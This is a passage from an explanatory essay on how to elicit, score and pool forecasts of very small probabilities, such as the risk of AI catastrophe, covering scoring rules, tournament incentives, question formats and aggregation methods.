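Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that some scholars want scoring rules to punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimating is the worse mistake. They reply that forecasts should stay unbiased and that policymakers should account for the greater harm of underestimating when they decide what to do. They recommend educating policymakers who ignore any risk below 1%, because inflated forecasts would damage forecasters' credibility. The formula supports their position, because a reader who sees 9.2% can't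 tell whether the forecaster believes 9.2% or believes 1% and has responded to the incentive.

### Limits on scoring the tail

Many questions about catastrophe concern a quantity, such as how many people an accident might kill, and a forecaster can answer them with a probability distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, under any proper scoring rule, two distributions can have almost the same expected score even though their tails are completely different.

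The proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose accidents can't kill more than 1,000 people a year, but a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people. This raises the expected deaths by 8,000 a year but worsens the expected logarithmic score by only about a millionth. Under any other proper rule that meets some technical conditions, giving the heavy-tailed distribution a small enough weight also makes the loss in expected score negligible.

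Asking for the worst possible outcome doesn't help, because no scoring rule can give the true answer the best expected score in every case. Suppose scenario A can kill at most 1,000 people and scenario B at most a million. If B has any chance at all, the correct answer is a million. But when B is impossible, the rule must give "1,000" a better expected score than "a million". That advantage changes linearly with B's probability, so "1,000" still has the better expected score when B is barely possible.

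Less extreme features of the tail are easier to score. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high quantiles, such as the death toll with a 1% chance of being exceeded. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

Researchers can also weight the continuous ranked probability score, which revealed the errors in the language models' epidemic forecasts, so that only high thresholds count. Unlike multiplying the penalty after a disaster, this keeps the score proper, because the weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score put the good forecaster back ahead of the extremist, with a penalty of 0.018 compared with 0.575.

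But weighting doesn't supply the missing data. Lerch and colleagues also drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast whose tail was somewhat too light with one whose tail was much too light. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the worse forecast. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that puts the least probability above it scores best, just as 0.01% beats 0.1% in a short test. The researchers concluded that weighted scores are generally little better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

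### Prizes for the winner

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if each extra point of score adds the same amount to the reward, but many contests pay only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 forecasters all believe that an event has a 1% chance, and one prize goes to whoever has the best score, with ties settled by lot. If everyone says 1%, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. If one forecaster says 2% while the rest say 1%, she wins outright if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 1%. If she says 0.9%, she wins outright if the event doesn't happen, which raises her chance to 99%.

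Others can reason the same way and undercut the 0.9%. In one stable result, 990 people say 0% and ten say 100%. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of the prize, and nobody can improve it by changing their answer. The average forecast is still 1%, but the median is 0% and nobody has stated their belief.

The incentive to gamble is weaker when there are many questions, but a forecaster who is behind still has it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, complains that most experiments on a related family of scoring methods add bonuses for top performers, which undermines the incentives the experiments are meant to test.

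A sponsor can avoid this by paying each forecaster by their own score. But under the Brier score, the difference between saying 0.1% and 0.01% would be worth a tiny fraction of a cent, even at $1,000 a point.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Nobody could collect any of these payments after human extinction, just as nobody could collect on a bet, so a forecaster who wants the money should say 0%. Lehmann gives the everyday example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt, and whom the firm will pay only if it doesn't. The forecaster's dilemma creates the opposite incentive, and the best answer there is 100%.

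Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides people with strong track records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If both teams are skilled and expect each other to work hard, each person's best prediction of that median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

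Other answers can also be stable. In one example, forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy forecaster writes 0, one who does a quick search writes 100 million, and one who builds a serious model writes 500 million. If everyone expects everyone else to write 0, 0 wins the prize. But if the prize requires all the answers to match, and the others know that at least one person will always do the serious work, they have to do it too in order to win.

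Private knowledge is another difficulty. If a researcher has seen an obscure report suggesting that a catastrophe is more likely, and nobody on the other team has seen it, she will lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams won't help with confidential results from an AI company, because no outsider can find them.

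They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores in one group, to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters in another, and to people drawn at random in the control group. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation, so lower is better.

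| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error over five points of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring matched the Brier score on the first measure and did slightly but significantly worse on the second. Both groups beat the control group on both measures. The experiment was an easier test of the method than an extinction tournament would be because, as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting people they probably regarded as much better forecasters than themselves. Two groups of equal skill would have less reason to treat each other's answers as a guide to the truth. The lowest point of the distribution was also a 5% chance, so the experiment did not test probabilities as low as 0.1%.

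A related method, proxy scoring, compares each forecast with the group's average, which removes the luck in short tests. If the group's average is 0.1% and that figure is right, someone who says 1% gets the expected penalty from the first table on every question, whether or not the rare event happens. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. According to Lehmann, a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that it also improved people's judgements of low-probability events compared with simply asking them, by about as much as the Brier score did.

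The evidence for more elaborate methods is weaker. Lehmann reviewed over 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check and concluded that it was too early to recommend using them. In one experiment on peer prediction, which pays people when their reports fit those of others, participants soon learned over repeated rounds to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People on a flat fee were more honest. Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Most tests of it told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the method. That assurance often made answers more honest, but this doesn't show that the scoring itself works.

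### When the group is wrong

All these methods reward a forecaster for sharing the group's mistakes. If the true probability is 0.1% and the group's average is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores 0.014 worse under proxy scoring with a logarithmic rule than one who says 1%.

A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that forecasters can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters, working separately, predicted how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes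 reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was small on average.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

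The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is 32% would then predict high answers from everyone else and be badly wrong, while someone close to the typical answer would predict well without understanding anyone's argument. This would happen even if the typical answer were far too low.

The choice of reference group can also decide the result. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster loses α times the squared distance from the truth, because she cares about being right, and π times the squared distance from the others' average, because of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

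report = (α · own belief + π · expected answer of others) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.1%, and she cares nine times as much about winning a prize for matching the reference group as about reporting her true belief. She reports 2.7% if she expects the group to say 3%, as the tournament's AI experts did, and 0.35% if she expects it to say 0.38%, as the superforecasters did.

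Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that organisers should treat such scores warily, and trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict outcomes that can be checked. But most of those outcomes are ordinary events within a few years, so two teams could predict them well and still share a hundredfold error in their estimates of the probability of extinction.

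## Question formats and pooling methods that have been tested

The format of a question can change people's answers. The public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI went from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed. How several people's answers are combined also affects the estimate. Researchers have tested many question formats and pooling methods, but mostly on probabilities of 5% or more.

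### Answer formats

Asking for answers as "1 in X" removes the temptation to stop at 1%. But the survey that tried this format also added a list of examples, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The question also has no known answer, so the responses can't be checked for accuracy. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team and that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

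Asking for a count ("how many out of 20?") helps people who find percentages confusing. In an experiment reported in *Simple Belief Elicitation* (Schlag and Tremewan, 2020), 84 people guessed how many of 20 other players would choose a risky option in a game, and won a prize if they got the exact number. Another 84 gave a percentage under a more complicated payment scheme. Only 5% of the first group answered with the midpoint, compared with 27% of the second, and the first group took about a third as long. But its answers were no more accurate, with an average error of 25 percentage points compared with 23.

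This method needs many repetitions to measure a small probability. With 20 players, anyone who thinks the chance is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%, should guess zero. With n players the limit is 1 in n + 1, so someone who believes the chance is 0.1% should guess zero unless there are at least 999 players. An AI catastrophe has no repetitions. A survey could ask people to imagine 10,000 worlds like ours, but experts have struggled with a much easier version of that task. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) reports that two cancer specialists found it nearly impossible to picture 100 patients with a rare cancer and a particular set of features, and to say how many would have some further feature.

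Van der Gaag and colleagues then described each case in a sentence and asked how likely the feature was. The specialists marked their answers on a scale that had both numbers and words, and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. But the words introduced a new error, because the scale placed "improbable" at about 15% and the specialists took it to mean 5% or less.

Frequencies aren't clearly better for presenting forecasts either. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reports a weather experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood "10% chance" better than "1 time in 10", contrary to earlier research. In another experiment, people deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made far more mistakes when told the chance of winds *below* 20 knots. That suggests asking for the chance that a catastrophe happens, if the decision depends on that chance.

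A logarithmic scale gives the same space to each tenfold step. *The Improbability Scale* proposes one that counts powers of ten, so that 1 in 1,000 scores 3 and 1 in a million scores 6. It puts a birthday being tomorrow at 2.6 and being struck by lightning within a year at 5.4. Such a scale would make it as easy to choose 0.01% as 1%, but its length could influence the answers. Someone with no idea of the probability may mark the middle, which is 1 in 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 6 and 1 in 100,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. Such a scale does not seem to have been tested on events with known probabilities below 1%.

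For quantities such as a death toll, researchers can fix the probabilities and ask for the values. Instead of estimating the chance of more than a million deaths, a forecaster gives the number of deaths that has a 5% chance of being exceeded. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues tested both formats on 1,147 people. When the same people answered the same questions in a later survey, the correlation between their earlier and later accuracy scores was 0.58 in the fixed-probability format and 0.26 in the ordinary one. The fixed-probability format is therefore better at identifying good forecasters, although the two formats used different scoring formulas, which may explain part of the gap. Some people gave impossible answers, such as a 25th percentile below their 5th percentile. The study did not ask for percentiles more extreme than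 the 5th and 95th.

### A balanced list of reference events

People who can't picture 1 in 100,000 may still be able to say whether a danger is more or less likely than death by lightning. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris suggests testing such comparisons. The risk is that people will base their answers on the events listed for comparison.

Researchers could measure this by showing different lists to randomly chosen groups. The probabilities of these seven events are between 6 and 15 times apart:

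| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rolling a six with one die | 1 in 6 |
| Rolling a double six with two dice | 1 in 36 |
| A stranger's birthday is tomorrow | 1 in 365 |
| Four of a kind in a five-card poker hand | 1 in 4,165 |
| An American dies from a bee or wasp sting | About 1 in 50,000 |
| A royal flush in a five-card poker hand | 1 in 649,740 |
| A random newborn becomes US president | About 1 in 10 million |

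One group would see all seven events, a second only the first four, a third only the last four, and a fourth none. Everyone would answer in the form "1 in X" and could choose a probability outside their list.

On a logarithmic scale, the first four events average about 1 in 135 and the last four about 1 in 190,000, a gap of just over three powers of ten. If the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe differed only by a factor of two, the gap between their answers would be about a tenth as large on the same scale. If the medians differed by a factor of 1,000, the answers would mostly reflect the lists.

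Having three events on each side of 1 in 4,165 doesn't make the full list neutral, because the AI experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 are both in its upper half. Varying the list is safer than looking for the right one. The survey could also ask about a few dangers with known death rates. The answers would show whether a list makes people more accurate about ordinary risks, but not whether it helps with AI.

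### Tiny probabilities in simulated worlds

Morris also describes a plan to give skilled forecasters good incentives and test whether their answers about tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers can find the true probability. Morris notes that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger.

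The institute has since built simulated worlds, but it doesn't seem to have published any results on how well people forecast rare events. In the June 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues had ten people answer 24 questions about quantities in a strategy game, such as how many cities a civilisation would have. As a group, they did about as well as someone who gave every range of answers the same probability.

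In November, Lee and colleagues reported testing 24 language models on forecasts of rare events. In 940 of the questions, the models estimated the probability of events in simulated cities. Each event happened in at least one of 1,000 replays, but in no more than 5% of them. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. On 300 similar questions about the strategy game, the true probabilities averaged 2% and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Always answering 5% would have beaten every model on both sets, although a forecaster would have to know that all the events were rare.

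Some of this overstatement is the effect of random error described earlier, because Lee and colleagues chose the events by their true probability and gave the models only a written report on each world. In the strategy game, a simple rule based on how often similar events happened in other games also gave far too high an average, 17%. Lee and colleagues put many questions in a single prompt and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked. These results don't show how people would answer the same questions.

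### Splitting the question

In a 1994 study, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by breaking the problem into easier estimates and multiplying them. Breaking the problem up improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and hard to guess, but often reduced it otherwise. The study tested quantities rather than probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about how to estimate a 0.1% risk.

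Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend diagrams that split a catastrophe into conditional steps, so that forecasters judge probabilities well above 1% for as long as possible. This should reduce errors by forecasters whose answers are too compressed near zero. But people may treat linked steps as independent or leave out other routes to the same outcome, as with Carlsmith's six steps.

Changing the categories in a question can correct for the habit of giving each of them an equal share. In the model given earlier, the stated probability is (1 − w) times the person's belief plus w times the event's equal share. Suppose one group sees two categories, AI catastrophe and no AI catastrophe, and gives a median of 6.8%. Another sees AI catastrophe and four futures without one, and gives 3.8%. The equal shares are 50% and 20%, so:

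- w = (6.8 − 3.8) / (50 − 20) = 0.1
- belief = (6.8 − 0.1 × 50) / 0.9 = 2%

The correction fails for very small beliefs. If people believed 0.02%, the two groups would answer 5.018% and 2.018%. With those answers rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, the correction would give a belief of exactly zero. Real answers vary by much more than this rounding, so varying the categories can reveal the equal-share habit but can't measure a belief well below 1%.

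### Asking the same question two ways

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which some AI researchers gave the year by which an advance had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats measure the same curve of probability over time, but the answers differed for every prediction in the survey. The paper averages the two sets of answers.

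Averaging the answers to two wordings of a question reduces dependence on either one, but it improves accuracy only if the wordings err in opposite directions. If one wording gives 1% and the other gives 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and nobody knows whether either answer is close to the true probability. Publishing both answers would at least show how much the estimate depends on the wording.

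Researchers can also check whether one person's answers fit together. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that people may give a group of outcomes a lower total probability than its parts add up to. Checking for this can catch careless answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe 0.3% by one route, 0.7% by all other routes and 1% in total is consistent, and would still be if every figure were a hundred times smaller. A second question may also suggest to people that their first answer was wrong.

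### Training and feedback

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Good Judgment Project forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. Brier scores hardly reflect errors in probabilities below 1%, so the result is little evidence that training improves estimates that small.

Calibration is harder to teach. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither learning the outcomes nor being scored with a proper scoring rule improved calibration. In the paper's own experiment, 300 beginners judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, first with the correct answers and then with an AI system's predictions. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more certain and better calibrated ones, and the third saw only yes-or-no predictions.

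Only the cautious probabilities clearly improved people's calibration on a later test without the AI. The average recalibration slope in that group rose from 0.29 before the training to 0.55 afterwards. With an intercept of zero, a slope of 0.29 means that about 21% of the cells people gave a 1% chance of cancer were cancerous, and a slope of 0.55 means that about 7% were. But the group had mainly learned to give less extreme answers, which would worsen the estimates of someone who already overstates rare risks. Half the cells in the experiment were cancerous, so it didn't test how people judge rare events.

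Feedback on rare events is slow. Someone who forecasts a different event each day, each with a 0.1% chance, will wait almost three years on average for one to happen.

A simulation can supply the true probability quickly. In Lee and colleagues' city simulation, 1,000 replays take less than two minutes on one processor core, so a forecaster who said 5% could then learn that the answer was 0.3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this kind of practice for probabilities below 1%, using both simulated worlds that tend to stay stable and ones where small changes grow rapidly. They also warn that a century of research shows that skills are hard to transfer even between similar subjects. A forecaster who learns how often fires break out in a simulated city may be no better at estimating the probability of AI catastrophe.

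### Mean, median and geometric mean

If five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, the mean is 2.2% and the median is 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, is also about 0.1%. The table shows how each result changes when one forecaster revises their estimate.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
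|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Highest forecast rises from 10% to 50% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| Lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.0000001% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.016% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The median is the best protection against a few careless answers, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. The geometric mean uses every forecast and treats a tenfold disagreement in either direction about equally. It works well when everyone is judging the same risk and their errors are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But a single forecast of 0% can reduce the pooled figure to zero.

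Another argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after new evidence arrives. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the geometric mean is about 1.0% either way. With the arithmetic mean, pooling before the update gives 18.5% and pooling after it gives 12.6%. Someone who regards the five forecasts as rival theories can reasonably defend the arithmetic mean, because the evidence also makes the more worried forecasters' theories more credible, so they should get more weight. With that reweighting, pooling after the update also gives 18.5%.

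A decision-maker needs the mean when any of the forecasts might be right and there is no reason to trust one more than another. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion under the highest forecast and $10 million under the lowest. The mean of the five forecasts is 2.2%, which gives an expected loss of $22 billion, while the median gives $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removes the risk is therefore worth buying according to the mean but not the median.

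The 10% forecast accounts for nine-tenths of that mean. If the decision-maker lowers that forecaster's chance of being right from 20% to 2% and divides the remaining weight equally among the others, the mean falls to 0.47%. Checking the reasons behind the highest forecast may therefore be more useful than collecting several more low ones.

### Weighting experts by their test scores

Roger Cooke's method of structured expert judgement can weight experts by how well they did on a dozen or so test questions, instead of weighting them equally. A calibration score measures how well an expert's ranges match the true values, and a second score measures how narrow those ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

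The weights need testing on questions that didn't help to set them. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

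That is good evidence for ordinary quantities, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. In Colson and Cooke's tests, the weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That may be a bad trade-off for estimating rare disasters, because a narrow range is likely to exclude them.

A dozen test questions are also too few to show whether an expert can tell 0.1% from 0.01%. Yet the pooled estimate could depend heavily on the weights. In the example above, the mean is 5.1% if the expert who says 10% gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, but 0.28% if that expert gets none. The test questions would also have to be about short-run results such as scores on AI benchmarks, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

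### Extremizing and recalibration

Averages of ordinary forecasts are often too close to 50%. In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons: forecasters make random errors near the ends of the scale, and each forecaster has only part of the available knowledge. Using the median instead of the mean avoids the effect of random errors, but divided knowledge still pulls both the median and the geometric mean toward 50%.

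Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a simple correction in the same year, which is to multiply the average log-odds by a number a:

logit(pooled forecast) = a · average of logit(individual forecasts)

If a is above 1, the result moves away from 50%. In a test on 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, the method beat several common ways of pooling. The tournament's organisers preferred questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% (see the section on track records).

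Applying such a correction to a pooled AI estimate of 1% could hide a real risk. With a = 1.5, the 1% becomes 0.1%. If the forecasts were instead too extreme, with a recalibration slope of 0.7, the right figure was 3.9%, about 38 times as high. For an event that would kill ten million people, that is the difference between about 10,000 and about 385,000 expected deaths.

The formula also assumes that everyone started from 50%, which is reasonable for a close election but not for a rare disaster. Suppose two experts both start from a 0.1% chance. Each then learns a different, independent fact that multiplies the odds by ten, so each says about 1%. Someone who knew both facts would say 9.1%. Extremizing with a = 1.5 turns their 1% back into 0.1%, as if neither had learned anything. The combined forecast should instead move up, further from the 0.1% starting point. To use the method on AI catastrophe,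 a researcher would need to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

Recalibration can learn its correction from past forecasts instead of using a fixed rule. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct other models' forecasts, using 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The corrections generally improved calibration and accuracy on 1,614 later questions and also helped on questions from Kalshi. But people's forecasts in the training data were sorted into 100 bins, so 0.1% and 0.01% fell into the same bin. Severe AI failure has no comparable set of past outcomes, and Le's results from prediction markets show that a correction learned on one subject may not suit another.

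### The designs compared

| Design | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested below 1%? | Fitness for one-off AI events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 in X" answers | Stopping at 1% | Weak: one public survey that also added examples | Yes, but with no known answer | Useful alongside percentages |
| Counts out of 20 or 100 | Saying 50% out of confusion | Moderate: randomised trial, no gain in accuracy | No | Poor, because there are no repetitions |
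| Logarithmic scale | Too little room near zero | None found | No | Worth testing |
| Reference events | No sense of scale | Weak: same survey as "1 in X" | Yes, but with no known answer | Only with several random lists |
| Fixed probabilities, people give values | Unstable accuracy scores | Good for reliability | No, lowest was 5% | Useful for death tolls |
| Splitting into steps | Compression near zero | Moderate, for quantities | No | Useful if people allow for linked steps and other routes |
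| Varied categories, or two wordings | Dependence on wording | Good that wording matters, weak as a correction | No | Reveals errors but can't fix tiny estimates |
| Training and feedback | Overconfidence | Good for courses on ordinary questions | No | Unknown, because skills may not transfer |
| Median | Careless answers | Strong, from arithmetic | Not against outcomes | Good for describing typical opinion |
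| Geometric mean of odds | Random errors in both directions | Moderate, on ordinary questions | Not against outcomes | Reasonable if nobody says 0% |
| Mean | Ignoring a worried minority | Strong in theory if forecasts are rival theories | Not against outcomes | Needed for expected losses, after removing careless answers |
| Performance weights | Poorly calibrated experts | Good but disputed | No | Weak, because few relevant test questions exist |
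| Extremizing or recalibration | Pooled forecasts too near 50% | Good on ordinary questions | No | Risky, because the direction of the error is unknown |
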